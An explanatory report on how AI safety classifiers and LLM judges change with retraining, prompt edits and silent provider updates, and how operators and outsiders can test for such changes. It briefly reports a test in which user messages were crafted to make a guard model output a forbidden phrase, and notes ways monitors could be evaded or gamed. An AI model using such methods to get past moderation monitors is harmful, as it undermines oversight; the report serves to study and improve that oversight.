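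The objection is right about the total number of errors, but the errors can fall on different people. Suppose a new version of the classifier in the worked example flags 4,900 harmless messages a day instead of 4,995. If the two sets don't overlap, the senders of those 4,900 messages face a review that they would not have faced under the old version. Gomez and colleagues argue that an undue restriction on one person's speech is no less serious because the same model corrected an error about somebody else. They also argue that restrictions that depend on a random seed violate the right to free expression under international law, although they acknowledge that this law mainly binds states.

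Even if the legal argument is wrong, replacing a classifier with a "better" version can cause practical problems. "Better" usually means better on average, and the GitHub results show that the losses can fall mostly on the content a moderator most wants to catch. The operator also has to establish that the new version is better, which takes more labelling when churn is high.

High churn alone isn't evidence that an update is bad, since most of the changes may be corrections. Sorting the changed items by sender and subject would show who gains and who loses.

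### Training the new version to agree with the old one

An operator can reduce churn by rewarding the new version for agreeing with its predecessor. In the main method that Cormier and colleagues tested, the new model learns from altered labels. Let y be the correct label, either +1 or −1, and let f(x) be the old model's score for item x. The new model's target is then

target = αf(x) + (1 − α)y, if the old model was right

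target = εy, if the old model was wrong

α and ε are settings between 0 and 1. With both at 0.5, an item whose correct label is +1 and whose old score was 0.6 gets a target of 0.8. If the old score was −0.2, the target is 0.5, so the new model is still trained toward the correct answer, but less strongly. A higher α or a lower ε keeps the new model closer to the old one and makes it slower to correct errors.

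Cormier and colleagues tried this with three kinds of model on three datasets, including one for predicting popular news articles and one for predicting buzz on Twitter. At the default settings of 0.5, churn fell by 14% to 46% across all nine combinations. The new version's accuracy differed from that of ordinary retraining by −0.4 to +0.2 percentage points.

A loss of 0.4 points can erase most of an update's intended gain. In the combination where this loss occurred, ordinary retraining improved accuracy by 0.6 points over the old version, while the low-churn method improved it by only 0.2. Stronger settings can reduce accuracy further. When the researchers repeated the procedure 30 times in a chain, one model's accuracy dropped sharply once α exceeded 0.8.

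Yan and colleagues' method targets negative flips in image classifiers. It trains the new version to agree with the old one, giving extra weight to items the old version classified correctly, so the new version is less likely to copy old mistakes. They found that negative flips fell further, with no effect on the new model's accuracy, when the old version was an ensemble (several networks whose outputs are combined). An operator whose deployed classifier is a single network doesn't have that option for its next update.

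Sheng and Lu tested a way to limit the damage after an update by sending the items most at risk of a negative flip back to the old model. This was only a proof of concept, and several of the signals they used to identify those items require access to the model's internals. The method also requires the old model to remain available, and Ma and colleagues noted that OpenAI had already scheduled four of their five models for retirement.

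All these methods treat the old version as a reference. That helps if its effective criteria were the authorised ones, but if they had already drifted, training the new version to agree with it would help preserve the drift.

### An acceptance test for updates

An operator can set limits in advance and reject any update that exceeds them, instead of changing how the new version learns. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, built such a test around Llama-Guard-3, an open-weight classifier that labels exchanges with a chatbot as safe or unsafe. They left the classifier unchanged and added a small correction layer, which uses the classifier's internal state to estimate the probability that each verdict conflicts with the operator's written policy. The layer reverses a verdict when that probability is above 50%.

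A rise in doubtful verdicts sets off an alarm that the traffic may have changed. The operator then labels 300 recent items, retrains the correction layer on them and tests it on 300 others. The system accepts the update if the true-positive rate is no more than 5 percentage points below its level before the change and the false-positive rate is no more than 5 points above its own. If the update fails, the operator labels another 300 items and tries again, for up to four attempts. After a fourth failure, the system escalates the case, and the remaining option is to retrain the classifier itself.

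Sandoval and Topcu simulated 100 changes in traffic by gradually mixing in categories of harmful content that the correction layer had not seen in training. The system accepted an update in 79 cases, 64 of them at the first attempt, and escalated the other 21. It used a median of 600 labels, which is a modest number for a company.

An update can pass the test without improving the system, because the test only checks that the system stayed within its limits. Among the 79 accepted updates, the true-positive rate rose in 44, stayed the same in 27 and fell in 8. A limit of 5 percentage points also has very different consequences for the two error rates. In the worked example, it would allow the false-positive rate to rise from 0.5% to 5.5%, which would increase wrong flags from 4,995 to 54,945 a day. However, no accepted update in the study raised the false-positive rate by as much as one point.

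The test is also noisy. In one case the researchers followed in detail, only 47 of the 300 test items were unsafe, so a single unsafe item moved the true-positive rate by 2.13 percentage points. The updated correction layer failed on those 300 items but passed on a larger set of 2,820. The problem would be worse in a live service with one threat per thousand messages, because 300 random messages would usually contain no threats.

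That case was also the only one in which the researchers retrained the classifier, which was their last resort. Without the correction layer, the retrained classifier found more unsafe items but exceeded the limit on false positives in four of five runs. With a refitted layer, it passed all five runs on the larger set. The original classifier with an updated layer also passed on that set, so the experiment doesn't show that retraining was necessary.

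The limits can shift over several updates because each accepted version's test result becomes the standard for the next one. Four updates in a row could each lose nearly 5 points of the true-positive rate and still pass, for a total loss of almost 20 points. Sandoval and Topcu don't report that this happened, but an operator could prevent it by comparing every version with the original standard as well as with its predecessor.

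The limits also don't cover churn. The extreme update in the worked example, which replaced 86% of the flagged set without changing either error rate, would pass easily. Retraining in the detailed case happened to change little. In each run, 4 to 8 of the 1,290 items set aside to check for side effects went from right to wrong, and 3 to 8 went from wrong to right. A regulator could close this gap by including in a change plan a separate limit on churn or a requirement to review the changed items.

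Another language model, GPT-5-Nano, produced the correct answers for these tests by applying the written policy. The researchers stored and reused its labels, which kept the standard fixed. An operator who got new labels from a newer model at each update could change the standard without noticing.

### From benchmarks to live traffic

Churn rates measured on benchmarks don't transfer directly to a live service, partly because benchmarks contain so much harmful content. In the four datasets that Gomez and colleagues used, 42% to 59% of the items were toxic. They also ran the ToxiGen models on WikiDetox, a collection of Wikipedia comments of which 7.7% are toxic. Pairs of models disagreed on an average of 6.3% of the comments, so churn was almost as large as the share of toxic comments.

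If two versions of the classifier in the worked example shared three quarters of their errors, as the ToxiGen models did, about a fifth of the flagged set would change at each retraining. This is a guess, though a more plausible one than the theoretical maximum of 86%. New training data or a new base model could change more of the flagged set than a new random seed does, and training the versions to agree could reduce the change.

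Operators also adjust other parts of a live system when they replace a model. *Does Your Model Launch Have a SafetyNet?*, from the fraud-score vendor Sift, reports that most customer uses of its scores are sensitive to shifts in the score distribution, so replacing a model reduces stability even when the new one is better. Like developers who use OpenAI's moderation scores, these customers may have to recalibrate their rules after an update. The experiments on toxic text compare final labels and don't include this recalibration.

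These experiments also use fixed collections of text, so they can't measure whether people would rewrite posts to avoid a new version, or whether reviewers would become less careful after a run of wrong flags. An operator can compare the old and new versions on its own traffic before switching, but outsiders need access to both, and a hosted model may be withdrawn soon after its replacement arrives.

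## Experiments on editing the instructions of language-model classifiers

Researchers have studied edits to policy prompts by keeping the model fixed and varying the prompt. Some edits only reword a policy, while others deliberately change its meaning. If rewording alone changes many decisions, operators can unintentionally change the criteria the classifier applies.

### From policy prompt to decision

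OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends writing a policy prompt for this open-weight model in four parts. The instructions tell the model what to do and how to answer, the definitions explain key terms, the criteria separate violations from permitted content, and the examples are a few labelled cases near the boundary between the two.

The operator puts this prompt in the system message, which carries instructions, and puts the content to classify in the user message. The model writes out its reasoning and then answers in the requested format, such as a single 0 or 1.

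Changes to any part of the prompt can affect the answer. The guide suggests 400 to 600 tokens (a few hundred words) per prompt, and warns that adding more policies to a prompt reduces accuracy by a small but meaningful amount. An operator who adds a self-harm policy to a prompt about threats may therefore change which threats the model flags. The output format also matters because, according to OpenAI, the model reasons more carefully when it has to give a rationale than when it returns one digit.

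Other software may also add text to the prompt. The Mozilla.ai documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a wrapper that appends its own output instruction to the operator's policy.

A 0-or-1 answer provides no score on which to set a threshold, but an operator can create a similar control. The guide's sample output includes a confidence level, so an operator could flag only high-confidence violations. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a model with a third label, "Controversial", for content whose classification depends on context or policy. The operator decides whether to treat controversial content as safe or unsafe, and can reverse that decision without changing the prompt.

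### The accuracy of gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which models received several policies at once. The share of items labelled correctly under every policy was 46.3% for gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, 43.6% for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, 43.2% for OpenAI's general-purpose gpt-5-thinking, and 52.2% for an internal model called Safety Reasoner.

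These figures understate how accurate the models are on individual policies, because one wrong label makes the whole item wrong. A model that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies, with independent errors, would get all five right 47% of the time. OpenAI doesn't state how many policies it used. On two public datasets of harmful and harmless text, the larger version had F1 scores of 82.9% and 79.3%.

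OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that gpt-oss-safeguard needs so much time and compute that it is hard to run on all of a platform's content. It also warns that the model's written reasoning can include invented material that doesn't reflect the policy in the prompt. An auditor therefore can't rely on that reasoning as a record of the criteria the model applied.

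Another weakness is that the person being monitored writes the user message. In one test, user messages were designed to make the model output a phrase the system message had forbidden. The larger version resisted 72.8% of the time and the smaller one 51.2%, both somewhat worse than the models they were built from. The test involved no classification, so it doesn't show how often a user could prevent a flag.

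### Rewording a policy without changing its meaning

Palla and colleagues tested how much the style of a policy affects classification accuracy. They used GPT-4o-mini to classify playlist requests from a set of 2,115 labelled by moderators at a music platform. They rewrote the policy descriptions in several styles, including bulleted, concise and verbose. The model was most accurate with the bulleted version and least accurate with the verbose one.

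A version with altered punctuation averaged 78.90% accuracy, and the concise version averaged 78.97%. But their accuracies within categories differed, so the two prompts must have led to different decisions on some requests. Style also affected larger models, but less. In one comparison with nearly equal averages, accuracy on hate was about five points higher with wording meant for human annotators than with bullets. The paper doesn't report what share of decisions changed.

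Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, found much larger effects in a related task. Zhang used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a "judge", a language model that classifies other models' output. It judged six models' answers to 400 harmful requests, using 12 prompts with the same definition of harm. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the prompt, so the prompts that gave those two rates must have disagreed on at least about a quarter of its answers. Even among prompts with the same structure and the same persona for the judge, the rate varied by up to 20.1 percentage points.

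Most of this instability was in the copyright category, where the rate moved by 39.6 points. No other category moved by more than 5.4 points, and harassment didn't move at all. Zhang suggests that people can reasonably disagree about whether paraphrasing a protected text is harmful, so the prompt's wording can have more effect. The study had no human labels, so it can't show which prompt was right.

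Two prompts that look equivalent may still differ slightly in meaning. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) therefore had three annotators compare each rewritten prompt with the original on six points, including scope, exceptions and the strength of prohibitions, and kept only the rewrites that all three considered equivalent. The LLM judges then labelled records of AI agents' actions as safe or unsafe.

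Language models can also give different answers when the same prompt is run twice. Weng and colleagues therefore calculated

excess flips = share of verdicts changed by a rewrite − share changed by rerunning the original

The table gives their results. "Equivalent rewrites" combines changes to sentence structure, changes to vocabulary and moving the exceptions to the front of the policy. The last column comes from a separate test with a strict and a lenient policy, and isn't adjusted for rerun noise.

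| Judge | Rerun noise | Equivalent rewrites, excess flips | Moved exceptions only, excess flips | Strict to lenient policy, all flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

Each judge saw between 200 and 500 records. Half of those from the main benchmark were deliberately ambiguous, but the ambiguity doesn't explain the results, because the four smaller models still had excess flips of 2.7% to 6.5% on the clear cases.

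In Weng and colleagues' experiments, judges reacted far more to meaningful edits than to meaningless ones, although the paper concludes that the reactions were comparable in strength. The lenient policy changed 32% to 70.5% of verdicts, almost all from unsafe to safe. The largest excess for any equivalent rewrite was 10.4%, when Gemini received restructured sentences. (The paper's summary gives the maximum as 9.1%.) The effects of meaningless edits were still large for a system that flags less than 1% of its traffic.

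GPT-5.6 Sol, the only frontier model in the study, changed no more verdicts after a rewrite than after a rerun. Better models may largely solve the wording problem, but one model and one main policy are weak evidence for that. GPT-5.6 Sol's rerun noise of 6.3% would still be a problem, because identical messages could get different decisions under the same prompt.

### Answer order and output format

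Changing how a prompt sets out the possible answers can change what a classifier flags. *Safety-Flag* (2026) swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag". On XSTest, a benchmark with many harmless requests that look dangerous, the swap cut Llama-3.1-8B's false-alarm rate from 97% to 33%. Rewording the policy cut it to 49%.

The swap had a different effect on Gemma-2-9B. On an ethics benchmark, its false-alarm rate fell from 26% to 4%, but the share of violations it missed rose from 6% to 46%. Qwen2.5-7B changed much less on XSTest, where its false-alarm rate stayed between 16% and 24%. Both are small models from 2024. The figures are error rates, so the share of individual decisions that changed could be higher than the differences between those rates.

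Formatting also caused trouble for Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2024), in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*. They studied social scientists' use of language models to label tweets, news articles, manifestos and survey answers. A separate program paraphrased each prompt, from near-copies to garbled versions, and GPT-3.5 applied the results to up to 500 texts per task. The researchers measured agreement between prompts with Krippendorff's alpha, which is

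α = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance

A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance-level agreement. Researchers often take 0.8 as a sign of strong agreement between human annotators. Agreement on several tasks, including judging the tone of news articles and the stance of tweets, fell below 0.8 or fluctuated even when the paraphrases stayed close to the original. In the task of naming a voter's most important issue, the problem came mainly from answers that weren't in the requested format, and agreement rose sharply once the researchers removed them.

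A monitoring system must also handle malformed answers. If it treats them as "safe", an edit to the instructions that produces more of them will shrink the flagged set even if the model applies the policy as before.

### A two-line policy and two added words

The following policy and messages are invented. Suppose a prompt contains these two lines:

- Flag messages that threaten physical violence against a person.
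- Do not flag jokes, fiction or news reports.

Someone then changes "threaten" to "threaten or glorify". The table shows how a person might read each version. A model could decide differently.

| Message | Original policy | Edited policy |
|---|---|---|
| "I'll break your jaw tomorrow." | Flag | Flag |
| "That gunman was a hero." | No flag | Flag |
| "Nothing beats watching a boxer get knocked out cold." | No flag | Probably flag |
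| "Grandad was right to shoot that officer in 1944." | No flag | Unclear |
| "Best stabbing scene in any film this year." | No flag | Unclear |
| "Ha, he deserved that punch." | No flag | Unclear |

The unclear cases depend on what "glorify" means and whether the exceptions still apply. A sample policy on dangerous activities in OpenAI's guide defines glorification as making an activity look "exciting, admirable, funny, or desirable in ways that could encourage imitation". With a similar definition, a joke about a punch could count as glorification under the first line and be exempt under the second. The guide advises operators to specify which rule takes precedence in such conflicts, but this prompt doesn't.

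At the service with 1,000,000 messages a day, the classifier makes 5,895 flags, 900 of them correct. Suppose 4,000 messages a day praise violence without threatening anyone, and the old prompt flagged none of them while the edited prompt flags half. The edit then increases the number of flags by 34%, to 7,895. Under the original rule, precision falls from 15.3% to 11.4%. Under the new rule, all 2,000 added flags are correct and precision rises to 36.7%, so the wider scope looks like an improvement.

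Real policies grow in similar ways. Palla and colleagues traced a hate policy through increasingly detailed versions, the fullest of which adds "promoting or glorifying" hate groups and figures. Average accuracy rose as the descriptions became more detailed, though the effect varied between categories.

### Text that anyone can read and many can change

A prompt is easier to oversee than a model's weights. A judge, regulator or user who saw the old and new prompts side by side would notice the words "or glorify" at once and could object to them, whereas nobody can find a new criterion by reading a list of changed weights. An operator can also reverse a bad edit in minutes, without retraining the model.

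But a reader of the prompt sees only part of what determines the flags. Weng and colleagues found that moving an exception changed verdicts, even though annotators confirmed that the policy's meaning was unchanged. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) adds that the model may also have instructions from the company that built it, which take priority over the operator's policy. An operator can avoid a hosting service's hidden instructions by running an open-weight model on its own computers, but the policy's wording will still affect what gets flagged.

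The speed of editing a prompt also weakens oversight. Relabelling examples and retraining a model usually takes time and involves several people, any of whom may ask why the criteria are changing. A single employee with access to the prompt can change them within hours. Neumann and colleagues point out that careful writing and testing slow the process in practice, but an operator can skip both. OpenAI's guide presents being able to try alternative definitions in production as an advantage. During such a trial, two people who write the same message could be subject to different rules.

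Prompts seem easier to govern than weights if the operator controls who can edit the prompts and tests every edit. Without those controls, being able to read a prompt helps only people who know it has been edited and can obtain both versions.

### What would count as a regression test

In software engineering, a regression test checks that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. OpenAI's guide recommends running a revised policy through the model before rollout to find definitions that are too broad, but it sets no pass mark. *Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (2024) suggests checking stability by running several paraphrases of a prompt on a subset of the data and comparing the labels.

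A stricter test for a monitoring prompt would use a fixed set of items. The operator would run the current prompt on them several times to measure how much its decisions vary between runs, then run the edited prompt and list every item whose decision changed. An edit meant only to reword the policy would fail if it changed more decisions than rerunning the current prompt does.

If an edit is meant to change the policy, the operator should write down beforehand which kinds of item will change classification and in which direction. In the invented example, praise for the gunman should become flagged and the film review should not. The edit fails if other kinds of item change, or if the expected ones do not. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tests for the second failure with images. It keeps an image fixed and changes the policy so that the correct answer reverses, which shows whether a model follows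 the new policy or a general idea of what is unsafe.

The choice of test items matters because flags are rare. If none of 300 random messages changes, the true rate of change could still be about 1%. In the worked example, that is 10,000 messages a day, more than the total number flagged. Weng and colleagues treated excess flips above 5% as practically significant. That limit may suit a benchmark, but on this service it would allow 50,000 changed decisions a day.

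Simple agreement is a poor measure for the same reason. The two equally accurate versions that shared only 800 flags would have 99% simple agreement but a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.13, which correctly reflects how little their flagged sets overlap.

The operator therefore needs a test set with many past flags and near misses, including items that people labelled under the authorised wording, as well as paraphrases of the items. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found that natural paraphrases reversed 36% to 75% of six guard models' confident "unsafe" labels, but under 1% of their confident "safe" labels. A prompt might pass the test on the original messages but fail when users phrase them differently.

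As with a retrained model, the operator should also compare the old and new versions of the prompt on recent traffic. If a fast classifier already selects content for a slower model, the operator needs to run the two prompts only on that content. Barrie and colleagues estimate that a scaled-down version of their checks would cost a researcher between $3 and $150 with GPT-3.5, though newer reasoning models may cost more.

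A result applies only to the configuration tested. Weng and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini was the most stable of the four smaller judges under one policy and the least stable under another, so an operator can't rely on a result obtained with a different policy. Operators also need to repeat the test when a supplier replaces the base model, even if nobody has edited the prompt. Weng and colleagues propose reporting stability results on a "Judge Card" that also records the model version, output format, number of reruns and date.

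A policy's version record can affect a classifier's decisions if the operator stores it in the prompt. When Weng and colleagues added irrelevant details such as version numbers and review notes to a policy, 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts changed, mostly from safe to unsafe. Some of those verdicts might have changed on a rerun with the original policy, but the result is still a good reason to keep version labels in a separate file.

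Palla and colleagues propose a "prompt genealogy", a history of every edit and the reason for it. They acknowledge that documenting every changed comma would be burdensome, but that ignoring small edits would leave some large effects unexplained. An operator can keep a brief automatic record of every edit and require a full explanation when a regression test shows that an edit changes more than a set number of decisions, however small the edit is.

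## Outside measurements of deployed services

Anyone who can send content to a classifier and see its outputs can test it for changes without the operator's help. The tester saves the outputs, sends the same content again later and compares the results. Researchers have done this with Perspective API, a free service from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw that scores text for toxicity.

### Perspective API

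Jigsaw launched Perspective in 2017. A website sends it a comment and receives scores between 0 and 1 for toxicity and other attributes such as threats and profanity. Under Jigsaw's definition, a toxic comment is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably drive others out of the conversation. The website decides what score is high enough to act on. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) recount in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that the service handled 500 million requests a day at its peak and that publishers including the New York Times built it into their comment systems.

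Jigsaw often retrained the model, and customers couldn't keep using an earlier version. It announced some updates in an online group but told users that it couldn't announce them all and that scores might change without notice. Jigsaw had good reasons to retrain. Slurs and coded language change, as Hartmann and colleagues point out, so without retraining, the model would probably have missed more and more abuse. Early versions also gave high scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man", a fault that Jigsaw publicly reported.

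In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of the updates using RealToxicityPrompts, a public dataset of nearly 100,000 prompts (sentence openings) that Perspective had scored in 2020 or earlier. They sent the same prompts to Perspective again in February 2023 and counted those scoring above 0.5 as toxic.

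About 10,000 prompts had changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 had changed from non-toxic to toxic. The paper reports a 49% fall in the number of toxic prompts, but its counts, 21,744 before and 11,676 after, give 46%. A website that hid everything scoring above 0.5 would have hidden about half as many of these prompts in 2023 as in 2020 without changing its settings.

The 232 prompts that joined the toxic group show that Jigsaw did more than lower every score uniformly. A uniform reduction has the same effect as a higher threshold, which can only remove prompts from the group. Scores for threats also shifted about twice as much as scores for toxicity.

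Many of the largest changes look like corrections. The score for a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02. Several prompts newly classified as toxic contain a swear word joined to another word, which the older model had apparently not detected. But these are extreme cases, and without human labels for the whole dataset, the rescoring can't show whether Perspective became more accurate overall.

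The updates also affected published research. HELM is a public benchmark that ranks language models, partly by the share of their output that Perspective labels toxic. It added models at different times and kept each one's original scores. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored output of all 37 models in April 2023, when HELM was about six months old. The toxic share changed for 13 models, which caused 24 changes in the ranking. One OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd because its toxic share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored another group's method for making language models less toxic, published a few months earlier. Its measured toxicity dropped from 33.2% to 23.6%, and they found no announcement from Jigsaw that would explain the difference.

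Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Of these, 83 compared it with other systems, 140 used its scores to study online discussion, filter training data or evaluate language models, and 18 were critiques. Results from different dates may not be comparable, but Hartmann and colleagues didn't estimate how many findings would change after rescoring.

Jigsaw will close Perspective on 31 December 2026, after which nobody will be able to run new checks on it. Hartmann and colleagues quote Jigsaw's explanation that it is "setting our sights on new challenges". So that researchers can still compare other classifiers with Perspective, Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. Researchers can't use this archive to score new text or recover the versions that Jigsaw had already replaced.

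Switching to another free service may not solve the problem. OpenAI's moderation service uses a model name ending in "latest", and Hartmann and colleagues warn that the model behind it may change. The longitudinal study of moderation services found that OpenAI's classifier stayed constant between public updates, but customers have no guarantee that this will continue.

### What providers disclose

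Outsiders can also check whether a company's documents would let them notice a change. Abraham and Bucknall did this in their Silent Updates Scorecard for nine companies that offer their own language models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and for seven hosts that run models for customers, such as Amazon's Bedrock and Together AI.

One rater answered 29 questions about each of the nine companies, using public documents and ordinary customer access, and four separate questions about each host. The rater saved the evidence for every score. When all the companies scored zero on a question, the researchers searched for counterexamples. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores but didn't score the companies independently, so the study can't show how often two raters would agree.

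| Practice | Companies |
|---|---|
| Puts a version or date in model names | 9 of 9 |
| Keeps a public changelog | 8 of 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Documents a way to stay on one fixed version | 5 of 9 |
| Documents changes in how existing versions behave | 3 or 4 of 9 |
| Marks safety-relevant changes in the changelog | 2 of 9 |
| Names the exact version that its safety evaluation tested | 1 of 9, in part |
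| Lets an outsider tie a response to the evaluated version | 0 of 9 |
| Ties its content policy to a model version | 0 of 9 |

It is unclear whether the count for behaviour changes is four companies, as in the paper's text, or three, as in the accompanying code. With either count, most of the changelogs record new models more reliably than changes to existing ones.

OpenAI had the highest total, 23 points out of 37, but its safety report for GPT-5 doesn't specify which dated version produced the test results. The report describes tests of "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while developers can request a version called "gpt-5-2025-08-07". Anthropic comes closest to providing this information because one of its reports names a fixed version that customers can also request. Even so, an outsider has to trust that the name in a response is accurate.

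The zero for content policies matters more for monitoring. Each company's policy applies to its whole service, so a user can't tell which wording was in force for a particular model version. Hosts also differ. For example, Microsoft's Azure applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own service doesn't, so customers of the two services can be treated differently when using the same OpenAI model.

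One host, Replicate, has a stronger system. It identifies each deployed version by a content hash, a short code computed from the version's files. Any change to the files produces a different code, and customers can still run an old version by using its code. Abraham and Bucknall treat this as evidence that fixed, checkable versions are practical. A customer who can't recompute the code from the files still depends on Replicate's honesty, but would see a new code after an accidental or routine update.

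The scorecard measures disclosure, so a low score isn't evidence that a company made secret changes. It covers language models as products. The paper's definition of silent updates includes changes to safety classifiers, and the researchers propose rules on when companies should disclose these changes, but they couldn't inspect the classifiers themselves.

### Detecting a change from outputs alone

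A language model can give different answers to the same input even when the model hasn't changed. It often chooses words at random from several likely options, and even with that randomness turned off, its answers can vary with the hardware and with what other customers are sending. One different answer therefore doesn't prove that the service has changed. A tester has to collect several answers to each input at two different times and compare the distributions.

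Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed a widely used test of this kind in *Model Equality Testing*. The tester collects one sample of answers from a reference, such as the original model or the same service at an earlier date, and another from the service now. The similarity of two answers to the same prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The test then calculates

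distance = average similarity within sample 1 + average similarity within sample 2 − 2 × average similarity between the samples

If the two samples come from the same model, answers should resemble each other as much between samples as within them, and the distance should be close to zero. To see how large a distance chance can produce, the tester can mix the answers together, split them at random into two groups and recalculate the distance, repeating this many times. The tester reports a change if the real distance is larger than 95% of these random ones. By design, this gives a false alarm in about 5% of comparisons where nothing has changed.

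The calculation is simpler for a classifier that outputs only "flag" or "no flag". For one message, the distance is twice the squared difference between the old and new versions' flagging rates. If the old version flags a message on 20% of runs and the new version flags it on 60%, the distance is 0.32.

Gao and colleagues tried the test on language models that they had compressed to save computing power or altered to leave a hidden watermark in the text. With samples of 250 answers, an average of 10 for each of 25 prompts, the median detection rate was 77.4%. Replacing one model with another was easier to detect, and the test detected every such swap except some between closely related Llama models, where it detected about three quarters.

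They then tested 31 endpoints (each one host's version of one model) in the summer of 2024, comparing them with the Llama models that Meta had published and using a stricter false-alarm rate of 1%. Eleven endpoints differed from Meta's models, including all of Perplexity's, while all of Together AI's passed. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI. The paper discloses this and states that no host saw the results before publication.

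*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports weaker results. The same kind of test detected compression of smaller models less than 20% of the time, and often only about 5%, which is no better than the false-alarm rate. Classifiers trained to distinguish a compressed model's text from the original's did no better than guessing. Asking a model to identify itself didn't help either, because the answers rarely included reliable details such as its size.

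Some services also return log probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each possible next token and so contain much more information than the token itself. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends a model the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply and records the log probabilities. The values fluctuate slightly between requests, so the test compares averages over ten responses. It can detect a single extra step of training. Its main weakness is that few endpoints return log probabilities. Only 23% of those the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many hosts, did so.

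Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) got around this in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* by looking for "border inputs", prompts for which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied. With randomness turned off, a model normally gives the same first token every time, but on a border input it switches between the two. A tiny change to the model usually breaks the tie, so that one token appears every time.

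To find border inputs, the tester sends many short random prompts three times each and keeps those whose answers differ. The tester then collects 50 answers to each of five border inputs as a reference. Each later check needs only three answers per input, or 15 in total. The researchers found at least one border input on 73% to 78% of 131 commercial endpoints, depending on how hard they searched.

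The table compares the three tests. The last two rows use AUC, which here is the probability that a changed model gets a higher test score than an unchanged one.

| Test | Answers per check | Detection in controlled experiments | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing whole answers | 250 | 77.4% (median), with 5% false alarms | Under $1 per audit |
| Log probabilities | 10 | AUC of 0.92 | $0.14 a year, checking hourly |
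| Border inputs | 15 | AUC of 0.90 | $2.20 a year, checking hourly |

These figures come from different sets of models and changes, so small differences between them mean little. In the log-probability study, comparing whole answers detected the same small changes with an AUC of only 0.67 and would have cost $146 a year.

### Changes found in live services

Cheap tests make it possible to watch many services continuously. Chauvin and colleagues used log probabilities to check 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. For example, they detected 9 likely changes on 14 endpoints run by Fireworks and 11 on 71 endpoints run by Chutes. Adjusted for how long each endpoint was observed, these counts amount to about 2.2 likely changes per endpoint per year at Fireworks and 0.8 at Chutes.

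The border-input study checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them, a switch from one Mistral model to a larger one. Two others may be related to another entry in that changelog. The other five could be unannounced model updates, or changes in hardware or software that had little effect on users.

A deployed service can change without its operator noticing. Chauvin and colleagues cite a 2025 fault in Anthropic's infrastructure that made Claude's answers worse and went undetected for weeks, although at its peak it affected 16% of requests to one model. Regular outside tests might have caught it sooner.

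False alarms are a bigger problem for continuous monitoring than for a single audit. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run every hour, would produce about 438 false alarms a year for each endpoint. The number depends on the alarm threshold, so it can't be calculated from AUC alone. If a border input has two equally likely answers, three answers in a row will be identical by chance a quarter of the time. The chance of this happening for five such inputs at once is about 0.1%, which would still produce about nine false alarms a year with hourly checks.

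The researchers therefore counted a change only if the difference lasted at least four days. This rule removes most chance results, but it excludes short changes, such as a two-day trial of a new policy prompt. Nobody knows how many of the remaining detections were wrong, because hosts don't publish complete records to check them against.

### The limits of outside testing

The most sensitive tests reveal the least about what a classifier flags. A reply to the letter "x" may show that a model has changed, but not whether it now treats admiration for past killers as a threat. The only change may be a new graphics card. These tests can also miss changes that matter, such as a website raising the Perspective score at which it hides comments, because Perspective's own answers stay the same.

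To learn about the effective criteria, a tester has to send realistic content, as Pozzobon and colleagues did, and rare categories require a lot of it. In the earlier example, adding "or glorify" to a prompt led to 2,000 more flags a day among 1,000,000 messages. A tester who compared flagging rates on different random messages before and after the edit would need about 27,000 messages each time for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. If the classifier's results are consistent, a tester could instead send the same random messages both times, and about 1,500 would give a 95% chance of including at least one whose classification changed.

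A tester who suspected this change could find it with a few dozen messages that praise violence. But that requires guessing what the operator might change. A fixed set of test messages also goes out of date as slang changes, and an operator that knows the set could tune its classifier to perform well on it.

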